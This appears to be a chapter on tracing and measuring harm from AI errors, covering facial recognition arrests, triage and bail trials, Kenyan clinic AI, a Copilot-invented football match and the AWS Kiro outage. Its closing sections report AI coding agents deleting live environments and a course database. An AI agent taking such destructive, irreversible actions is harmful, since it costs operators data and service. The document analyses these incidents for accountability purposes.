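The city paid Williams $300,000, and a federal court will supervise the settlement for four years, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. According to the ACLU's summary of the agreement, *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up, and may not hold a line-up based solely on a match. Another ACLU summary (2024) lists rules for line-ups. Witnesses see one photo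 at a time, must state how confident they are, and may not learn that facial recognition identified anyone. The line-up may not use the photo that the search matched. This last rule would not have helped Williams by itself, because the detectives had already replaced the matched photo, from his expired licence, with a newer one. Requiring other evidence before a line-up would have protected him more.

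False confirmation can also spread between police forces. After someone impersonated account holders at banks in three Maryland counties, a facial recognition search wrongly identified Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler report that the bank's investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition software. Police in the other two learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. The warrants in all three counties came from one search and officers' own comparisons of the photos, though they could look like three separate findings.

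A judge who signs a warrant is another reviewer, and depends on the police for information. In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that a search had returned his photo with a 93 per cent similarity score. That score does not mean there was a 93 per cent chance that he was the man in the video. If a database held 10 million photos and one innocent person in a million scored that high, a search would return about ten innocent people. But the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the investigating officer treated the match as nearly certain.

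A restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a line-up. According to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, or that a search of licence plate records had found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Dillon's lawsuit is pending. In a similar case in Kentucky, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that Alain Vizcay Osorio could sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge found "good reason" to believe no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing.

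When reporters asked the Jacksonville sheriff's office about its arrest of a man named Richardson, it called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and pointed out that the victim had picked him from a line-up, according to Common Dreams. That would be a good answer if the line-up had been independent of the match. When the match supplied the suspect, anyone tracing the error needs to know what other evidence police had before they showed the witness any photos.

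Published counts of these arrests differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine in the United States as of March 2026. The ACLU counted 15 people in June. Kentucky is not among the ten states the ACLU listed, so adding Osorio would bring its count to at least 16. Nobody knows how many searches police ran over the same period, so these counts do not show how often a false match leads to an arrest.

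### Who owns the error after someone signs off

Many organisations consider whoever signs off an AI's output responsible for its errors, and there are good reasons for this. The reviewer can often find out things that the AI cannot, such as where a suspect was on the day of the crime. And if signing carries no consequences, people will sign without checking.

The argument is strong against detectives who had months to make a phone call. The ACLU of Maryland notes that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had been warned that a facial recognition match is not enough to identify or arrest someone. They ignored the warning, although the repeated failures also suggest that printing one on a report does little.

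The case for blaming the human is much weaker for the triage nurse, who had one minute per patient and whose managers discouraged overrides. Making the nurse sign every label would have given the hospital someone to blame without making any patient safer. The Tempe safety driver is an intermediate case, because the driver had time to brake but the job made inattention likely.

Ownership should therefore depend on whether the reviewer had the means to reject the output and, if not, on who withheld them. An investigator can establish both facts without deciding how much moral blame anyone deserves.

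### Measuring the pass-through rate

The tests above show whether one reviewer had a fair chance. To find out how well a check works in general, an organisation needs its *pass-through rate*, the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept and act on:

pass-through rate = wrong outputs that people acted on / all wrong outputs

In the triage example, the pass-through rate is 800/1,000, or 80 per cent. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians acted at least partly on 67 of 115 potentially harmful recommendations, or 58 per cent. Counting only the 25 they adopted in full gives 22 per cent. Anyone who reports a pass-through rate should therefore state what counts as acting on an output.

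Hospitals more often track how frequently staff overrule the AI, because the software can count this automatically, but this rate can be very misleading. Among the 10,000 triage patients with serious heart disease, nurses overrule 200 of the 1,000 wrong labels by keeping those patients in. They also overrule 10 per cent of the 9,000 correct labels, or 900, by sending those patients home. A manager might take the total of 1,100 overrides, or 11 per cent, as a sign that nurses are thinking for themselves. But about four in five of those overrides are mistakes, and nurses still accept 80 per cent of the wrong labels.

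The denominator of the pass-through rate is harder to obtain than the numerator because it includes the wrong outputs that staff caught as well as those they missed. The Detroit settlement, for example, requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could uncover more wrongful arrests, but it cannot produce a pass-through rate because it leaves out the false matches that detectives rejected before asking for a warrant. A hospital can avoid this gap by drawing a random sample of all the tool's labels and asking experts to rate those patients without seeing the label or the nurse's decision.

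If wrong outputs are rare, even a large sample will contain few of them. The alternative is to plant known errors. Airports do this with X-ray software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. For triage, the hospital could take old cases whose correct rating is clear, give some of them a wrong rating, and mix them with ordinary cases in a training session. Using live patients would be more realistic, but the correct rating would have to appear before anyone went home, and someone could die if that safeguard failed.

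If nurses accept 80 of 100 planted errors, the estimated acceptance rate is 80 per cent, plus or minus about 8 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 planted errors. The results also depend heavily on which errors the hospital plants. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned correct answers in 8 per cent of cases when no source seemed to support CORA's error and in 65 per cent when one did. A hospital that planted only absurd labels would conclude that its nurses catch nearly all errors. It is better to plant mistakes that the tool has made.

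The frequency of errors can also affect how many pass through. In both ChatGPT trials, half of the recommendations in the groups that received errors were wrong, which might make an alert physician suspicious. People who almost never meet an error tend to become less watchful, so the pass-through rate could be higher in daily work than in such trials. But a nurse at work can examine the patient and ask a colleague, which the physicians in the trials could not do. The hospital could plant one error in every hundred cases to imitate normal work, but it would then need 25,000 cases to test 250 errors. Most hospitals will have to accept a wider margin of error or a less realistic test.

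The pass-through rate also includes decisions that people would have made anyway, which could be up to 300 of the 800 discharges in the triage example. Giving some nurses the planted cases with no label, as in the experiment with reconstructed cases, would show how many. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals track how often staff agree with wrong advice, how often they override the tool, and how long checking takes. They also recommend redesigning or restricting the tool when reliance on it becomes unsafe. They leave that threshold to each hospital, which should set it before seeing its results.

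## Measuring harm across many cases when single cases cannot be settled

The hospital may never learn which patients died because of a wrong label, but it can estimate how many did by comparing two large, similar groups of patients. If nurses see the label for only one group, the other group's death rate shows roughly what would have happened without the label.

*Excess harm* is the harm in a group that used the AI beyond what the comparator would have produced:

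excess harm = exposure × (risk with the AI − risk with the comparator)

*Exposure* is the number of cases in which the harm could have occurred. In the hospital example, it is the number of patients with serious heart disease who go through triage. A count of deaths means little without the exposure, because fifty deaths would be 10 per cent of 500 such patients but only 1 per cent of 5,000.

The risk with the comparator is harder to find, because the hospital has to estimate it from patients whose nurses did not use the AI. How reliable that estimate is depends on why those nurses did not use the AI.

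### Showing the output at random

In a randomised trial, chance decides whether staff see the AI's output. Suppose the hospital runs the triage tool on every arrival but shows nurses the label for a random half, until each half includes 10,000 patients with serious heart disease. With the percentages used earlier, 502 of these patients would die in the half with labels and 580 in the half without. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 141 fewer deaths with labels. Differences in age, illness or staffing are unlikely to explain the gap, because chance formed the two halves.

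That result measures the overall effect of the tool. To isolate the effect of its errors, the hospital can use the labels that the tool produced but nurses never saw. Experts who do not know how the patients fared identify the patients whom the tool labelled wrongly, about 1,000 in each half. If 88 of these patients die in the half where nurses saw the labels and 58 die in the half where they did not, the trial has measured 30 excess deaths, with a confidence interval of about 7 to 53. In the earlier calculation, that figure was only an assumption.

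Even a randomised trial can mislead. A nurse who has read hundreds of labels may start judging unlabelled patients as the tool would, which makes the two groups more alike and hides harm as well as benefit. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising nurses instead of patients. But one nurse's patients tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. With *m* patients per nurse and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

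1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 90 patients per nurse, a correlation of only 0.0056 between outcomes for the same nurse's patients raises the number of patients a trial needs by half. A trial also provides little evidence about harms too rare to appear in it, or about hospitals unlike those that took part.

### The Dane County bail trial

The decision itself can be the harm. A judge may demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without it, but nobody can observe what that person would have done. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem* because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

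A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers measure the effect of a risk score across many cases. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on criminal history and age, for people who had just been arrested. A formula turned the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases people on a written promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The clerk assigned these numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which cases came with a printout.

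*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this design to count two kinds of wrong decision. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The court can observe false negatives but not false positives.

Random assignment makes it possible to measure the *change* in false positives anyway. The share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of them gets either a signature bond, and the court sees that they commit no crime, or unnecessary cash bail. If showing the score lowers the visible share by 2 percentage points, it must therefore have raised the invisible share by 2 points:

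change in false positives = −(change in people who get a signature bond and commit no crime)

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, for example, 211 of the 943 people whose cases were decided without the score got a signature bond and committed a new crime, compared with 202 of 948 with it, a fall of 1.07 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and committed no crime rose by 0.67 points, from 494 of 943 to 503 of 948, so unnecessary cash bail fell by the same amount. Wrong decisions therefore fell by 1.74 points in total, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this could easily be chance.

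The method rests on several assumptions. Whether the judge sees the score must be random, or at least unrelated to how people would behave once researchers account for recorded characteristics. Every kind of case must have some chance of being decided with the score and some chance of being decided without it. The score may affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told people that a computer had rated them dangerous and they behaved differently as a result. The score in one case must also not influence decisions in others, so the researchers used only each person's first arrest in the study period. They did not have to assume that they knew everything the judge knew. This is a great advantage because judges also had police statements and heard from lawyers.

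Anyone using the method has to decide how bad each kind of error is. With the tool, 170 patients in the triage trial would die after going home, compared with 300 without it, so there would be 130 fewer false negatives. But 1,530 would go home and survive, compared with 2,700 without it, so nurses would admit 1,170 more patients who would have survived at home. If the two errors counted equally, using the tool would be much worse than not using it. The tool comes out ahead only if an unneeded admission counts for less than a ninth as much as a missed death, and most people would probably agree that it should.

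The method also evaluates a decision only by what would happen after release. Some patients die even when nurses admit them, so in the triage trial the method would count the 130 deaths the tool prevented at home but omit 52 additional deaths in hospital, overstating the real reduction of 78.

In the 1,891 Dane County cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation agreed with it about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent when they did not. Their decisions did not become significantly more or less accurate. The researchers also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, but only as a range, because nobody knows what would have happened where the algorithm favoured release and the judge set cash bail. Even so, the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, as would Llama 3, a language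 model that the researchers gave the same information.

These were interim data covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the score was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But overall, 28 per cent of people committed a new crime when the score was available and 27 per cent when it was not, and violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

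Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score predicted behaviour poorly and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If seeing the score leads judges to move 13 in every 100 people to cash bail, and 5 per cent of those 13 are deterred, the score prevents less than one crime per 100 people.

The paper also concludes that the score caused no harm, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. If the full trial had roughly 4,700 cases, the margin of error on the one-point difference in new crime would be about 2.6 percentage points either way. The true effect could then be more than three additional people per 100 committing a new crime.

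### Staged rollouts

Many organisations will not withhold a tool at random, but few can install it everywhere on the same day. In a *staged rollout*, sites start at different times, and researchers compare the change at sites that have started with the change at sites still waiting:

effect = (change at sites with the AI) − (change at sites still waiting)

Suppose that in each of two groups of emergency departments, 5.8 per cent of patients with serious heart disease die. One group installs the triage tool. Over the same period, a better drug lowers the death rate everywhere by 1 percentage point. The death rate falls to 4.02 per cent in the departments with the tool and 4.8 per cent in the departments still waiting for it. The effect of the tool is −1.78 − (−1.00) = −0.78 percentage points, which matches the randomised trial.

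This comparison only works if both groups would have changed equally without the tool. If the best-run departments volunteer to go first, they may already have been improving faster, and the effects of good management would be mistaken for effects of the tool. The hospital group can guard against this by randomly choosing the order in which departments start using the tool and checking that their death rates were moving in parallel beforehand. It also has to watch for staff who move between departments and take new habits with them.

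The AI itself may also change during a long rollout. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time. They also cite an analysis of radiology devices in which about 45 per cent had received software updates. If a tool gets worse over two years, its results at the first site in month three may be a poor guide to its effect at the last site in month 24.

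### Before-and-after comparisons

An organisation that switches everyone to an AI tool at once can only compare its results before and after the switch. In the rollout example, deaths would fall by 1.78 points, and the organisation might credit the tool with the whole fall, although more than half of it came from the drug.

Comparing harm before and after a tool is introduced can also mislead. A hospital is more likely to buy a safety tool after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better with or without the tool. If an AI tool makes staff write fuller notes, recorded complications may rise even when actual complications haven't.

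Organisations also often change several things at once. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* covers Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which in 2014 adopted the same score as Dane County, along with related policy changes. A simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the score from that of the other changes. Mecklenburg had also been using a different risk assessment, so the comparison would be with the old tool rather than with unaided judges.

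Before-and-after evidence is most convincing when records go back years, the rate of harm jumps as soon as the tool goes live, and it falls back when someone switches the tool off. A small improvement over one year is weak evidence that the tool helped or that it did no harm.

### The Kenyan primary-care studies

Researchers have used more than one of these methods to study the AI adviser in the 16 Kenyan clinics. Agweyu and colleagues found 115 potentially harmful recommendations in 1,469 consultations (7.8 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.3), and 67 of the 115 reached the final notes.

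The AI also seems to have prevented mistakes. In the same 2024 review, physicians found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, and judged that changes made after the AI's advice removed the risk in 67 cases and reduced it in 51. The paper's abstract, unlike its results section, describes all 118 as fully mitigated.

Subtracting the 67 harmful changes from the 118 helpful ones would not measure the net benefit, because the risks varied in severity and likelihood. Some clinicians might also have corrected their notes without the AI, and there was no control group to show how many. Comparing consultations that used the AI with those that did not would not help much, since clinicians may have used it for harder cases.

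Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22 per cent of the beneficial advice and 58 per cent of the harmful advice. The gap may be less alarming than it looks, because when a harmful output endorsed a mistake already in the notes, a clinician could follow it by doing nothing.

Clinicians used the AI in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over the three months. If the reviewed consultations were typical, harmful advice reached the final notes in about 1,700 of the consultations that used the AI. This estimate is rough because the reviewers sampled only consultations that used the most detailed of the four available prompts. No injury is known to have occurred in the 67 reviewed cases, but by the formula used earlier for replays, that is compatible with a true injury rate of up to 4.4 per cent.

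A larger study compared about 20,000 visits to clinicians who used a later version of the tool with a similar number of visits to clinicians who did not. TIME reports that clinicians with the AI made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Many errors never hurt anyone, so these figures do not show that patients did better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed. The trial assigned 52 clinicians to use the AI and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The AI now checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians decided who had experienced *treatment failure*, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms,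 needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the researchers nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had used the AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant.

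The raw percentages slightly favour working without the AI, while the adjusted estimate favours using it, probably because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group but 9 per cent of the others. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the AI group would look worse even if the AI helped. The adjustment is therefore sensible, but the result in favour of the AI depends on it.

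Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 additional treatment failure per 1,000 patients. Over 78,366 consultations, one additional failure per 1,000 would add about 78 failures every three months. The range would be about 6 fewer to 9 more per 1,000 without the adjustment and with the allowance for similar patients that the researchers used in planning the trial.

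Some features of the trial could hide harm. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could share ideas, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to the AI. Both would pull the measured effect towards zero. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, a difference of 32, which is larger than the difference of 8 in treatment failures.

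The trial provides even weaker evidence about serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. But the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out nearly double the odds with the AI. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

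The trial also did not measure the effects of the AI's errors. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If clinicians acted on harmful advice in 4.6 per cent of consultations, as in the 2024 review, and one in ten of those led to treatment failure, the errors would add nearly 5 failures per 1,000 patients. The AI's good advice could prevent the same number of failures, and the trial would then find no difference.

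### What a zero average effect can hide

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a perfect trial usually cannot reveal how many people an intervention harmed. If half of all users click on a link under either of two web designs, switching designs may affect nobody, or it may lead half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. A trial cannot tell these cases apart because the click rates are the same in both.

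The trial does set limits. If *r*₀ is the risk of a bad outcome without the AI and *r*₁ the risk with it, the share of people harmed lies between

max(0, *r*₁ − *r*₀) and min(*r*₁, 1 − *r*₀)

Suppose the Kenyan adviser had no effect on average. The share of patients whose treatment failed because of it could then be anything from zero to 2.2 per cent. At the upper limit, the AI would have caused all 102 failures and prevented as many in other patients. This is very unlikely, but it is consistent with the two failure rates.

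Kallus narrows the range by splitting people into groups according to what was known beforehand. For all 10,000 heart patients in the triage trial taken together, the lower limit on harm is zero, because fewer die with the tool than without it. Splitting them by whether the tool's label was right raises the limit to 30 deaths, although the tool still prevents 78 deaths on balance.

In the early Dane County data, Imai and colleagues found hints of effects that cancel out. The score appeared to make judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with a high risk of reoffending, while the overall effect was close to zero. The evidence was only suggestive, and a researcher who tests enough subgroups will find some that differ by chance, so it is better to choose the subgroups before seeing the results.

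Individual stories have the opposite weakness. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Kenyan clinician, Njeri, who credits the AI with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The AI may well have made a great difference to that child, and the trial's average is consistent with her account. But her story can't show how often the AI leads another clinician to miss something.

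A net benefit also does not settle what a hospital owes someone its tool has harmed. The hospital could tell a bereaved family that the tool prevents 78 deaths for every 10,000 heart patients. The family could accept this, agree that the hospital should keep the tool, and still ask for an explanation and compensation, because the patients the tool saved are different people and their survival does not help the family.

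The hospital might reply that the tool lowered every patient's risk, so anyone would have agreed to it in advance. But if the tool regularly mislabels patients with unusual symptoms, it raised their risk from the start. Even patients who would have accepted the risk did not agree to bear the whole loss if things went wrong. Several countries, for example, compensate people injured by vaccines, although vaccines prevent far more illness than they cause.

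A compensation scheme would still need a way to decide who qualifies, because the triage trial can't show which deaths the label caused.

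## Three disputed cases: a football ban, a cloud outage and sinus surgery

Outsiders who want to know whether an AI error caused harm seldom have complete logs or trial data, and more often have a news report, a denial and a few documents. In the cases below, a police force, a technology company and a medical device maker have each disputed AI's part in what went wrong. The public evidence is enough to answer most of the question in the police case, but very little of it in the device case.

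### West Midlands Police and the invented match

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel with no away supporters in the stadium. The city's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other bodies discuss the risks of an event, had advised Villa not to give Maccabi any tickets, as West Midlands Police had recommended.

The police had planned to let the fans attend, but changed their position after meeting Dutch officers online and reading official reports about violence in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Cooke, then head of the inspectorate that covers police forces in England and Wales, told the home secretary what inspectors had found so far. A parliamentary inquiry, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel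 Aviv fan ban* (2026), gave more detail about the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | West Midlands officers discuss the Amsterdam violence with Dutch police |
| 7 October | The police brief the safety group orally, with no major inaccuracies |
| 8 October | The commander in charge of the operation asks the group to review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale because the idea has met with "challenge" |
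| 10 October | The commander replies with a letter that contains false statements |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises that Maccabi should get no tickets |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report that includes an invented match |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match did not come from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | The chief constable tells MPs that the force does not use AI |
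| 12 January | The chief constable writes to MPs that the match came from Microsoft Copilot |

The written report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, attributed the error first to "social media scraping" and then to a Google search. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But other people in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not finding out. It also saw evidence suggesting that whoever used Copilot was not authorised to.

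The evidence that Copilot produced the match is now fairly strong. A member of the force clearly told inspectors that it did and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact. Guildford's correction supports that account and went against the force's interest. Microsoft's failure to reproduce the error is much weaker evidence, given the limits of later replays.

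### Eight inaccuracies, one of them linked to AI

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and links only the invented match to AI.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
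| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag that fans pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
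| They threw members of the public into a river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Several of these mistakes have plausible explanations that don't involve AI. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about a match in Paris, so a listener could have attached the figure to the wrong city. Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". Nobody can check what the West Midlands officer heard, because there was no recording and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

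Cooke blames *confirmation bias*, the tendency to question information less when it supports what one already believes. Almost all of the errors made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous, as one would expect from confirmation bias. Part of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. A more careful force would probably have checked a fixture list and found that the match was invented.

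But AI may have contributed more than that one sentence. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It describes the false claims about the fans' behaviour as partly AI-generated, but does not say which ones. The other seven inaccuracies therefore can't all be attributed to people, and readers can't tell from the public documents which ones came from AI.

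### Whether the error caused the ban

The match that Copilot invented cannot have prompted the group to ban the fans, because the group gave its advice on 16 October and the match did not appear until the report for the 24 October meeting. Cooke reviewed recordings of both earlier briefings. The 16 October briefing contained neither the false statements from the commander's letter nor those that the written report later added.

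The letter of 10 October is harder to dismiss. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of its questionable information came from an AI search, and the letter reached the group's chair six days before the ban. The chair had asked for it because people were challenging the proposal, so false claims about Amsterdam could have helped overcome their doubts. Cooke also points out that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend, even if nobody repeated them aloud.

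The group would probably have excluded the fans even without the AI's contribution. The police already wanted to exclude away fans by 9 October, when the chair asked them to explain why, so the letter cannot have created that preference. An earlier Copilot search could have done so, but neither Cooke nor the committee gives its date. The group also seems to have needed little persuading. The committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, and Cooke found that the police argued so forcefully that members had little or no option but to agree.

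The police had other reasons for concern. In September they had received intelligence, which they rated as reliable, that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. They expected large protests, and in 2023 they had dealt with serious disorder by supporters of the Polish club Legia Warsaw.

The answer is less clear if we ask what would have happened had the police given the group an accurate account of Amsterdam, rather than just leaving out what Copilot had supplied. A review by the national football policing unit identified the force's assessment of Amsterdam as the "tipping point" for recommending a ban, so a balanced assessment might have led to a different recommendation. But that comparison removes the human errors as well as the AI's. Even if it showed that the force's false picture of Amsterdam affected the recommendation, it would not show that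 Copilot's contribution to that picture did.

The meeting on 24 October has to be assessed separately, because the chair promised a "wholly fresh consideration". The false report could have kept in place a ban that the group would otherwise have lifted. The invented match is unlikely to have made the difference, however, because the sentence about it that Cooke quotes does not mention any trouble between fans. Deleting that sentence would have left the case against Maccabi's supporters almost unchanged. The other AI-generated claims in the report could have mattered more. But Maccabi had announced on 20 October that it would decline any away tickets, so its supporters would probably not have come to Birmingham even if the group had lifted the ban.

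The police also raised their estimate of the number of Dutch officers in Amsterdam from 2,000 in the letter to 5,000 in the report two weeks later. This fits the committee's view that the police used the extra time to "harden" their evidence for a decision the group had already made.

On the public evidence, then, Copilot invented a match that the police used to defend the ban, but this error did not cause the original decision. AI-generated claims about Amsterdam may have contributed to that decision, though the ban would probably have happened without them. The dated Copilot history and the drafts of the letter could strengthen or overturn these conclusions.

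### The conduct investigation and the final inspection report

The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in January 2026. It said at the time that West Midlands Police had referred a senior officer and a staff member to it over the use of AI.

In August, the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. It saw signs that a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford, who has retired, might have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford and the senior officer allegedly failed to make sure that the written report was accurate. The IOPC is investigating two more senior officers for possible misconduct. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence but had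 not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

According to its announcement, the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The report can only have underpinned the decision to keep the ban, because the group had first advised it eight days earlier. Anyone who relies on the announcement alone could easily attribute too much of the ban to the invented match.

The inspectorate's final report, published in September, again describes the conflicting accounts of Copilot's use, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate recommends that chief constables require robust checks on intelligence and risk assessments that staff prepare with AI, and that members of safety groups declare when they have used it. With such a declaration, the Birmingham group would have known which claims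 to check first. West Midlands Police has since stopped using AI for similar intelligence work.

### The AWS outage

In December 2025 part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working. The Financial Times reported two months later that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, which drew on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, settings and other resources that a piece of software runs on.

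Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to the company, the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users change that setting.

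These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved and does not deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times's original story also included Amazon's "user error" explanation.

Someone at Amazon misconfigured a *role*, a set of permissions that determines what a person or program can change. Suppose the role allowed its holder to delete a live system when it should have allowed only small repairs. The environment would have stayed up if the permissions had been right, because Kiro's attempt to delete it would have failed, or if Kiro, the AI agent, had made a more cautious choice. The wrong permissions and Kiro's choice therefore both pass the but-for test, and a fault tree would put them under an AND gate.

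Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. This is surely true of outages in general, but an investigator has to ask how likely it was on this occasion. Let *q* be the probability that an engineer with the same permissions, working on the same problem, would also have deleted the environment. If the deletion would have caused the outage whoever ordered it, the probability of necessity for Kiro's choice, compared with an engineer doing the job, is

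PN = 1 − *q*

If only one engineer in 20 would have deleted the environment, the probability is 95 per cent. If deleting and recreating it was the standard repair and 19 in 20 would have done so, the probability is 5 per cent, and "coincidence" would be a fair description. Amazon's public statements contain no evidence about *q*. The company could estimate it by asking engineers who don't know what Kiro did to fix the same fault in a copy of the system.

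Even a high probability of necessity would not prove that Kiro made an *error*. If someone had told it that the environment was a disposable copy, deleting it may have been a sensible response to false information. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar case. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop made the live site look safe to delete, and the agent erased it along with a database holding years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS staff, and wrote that letting the agent make and carry out the changes on its own had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. His account includes the setup mistake, the agent's action and the missing checks as causes, while Amazon's reply about Kiro mentions only a setup mistake.

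The Financial Times's sources said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention. Amazon's point about authorisation doesn't contradict this, because someone may have turned the default off or approved the deletion without reading the request closely. An investigator could tell which happened from the agent's settings and a log of approvals. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that such access did not always need a second person's approval before.

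The Financial Times also reported that AI tools had caused at least two outages at AWS. Amazon called the claim about the second "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore acknowledged the event but denied that it had affected AWS.

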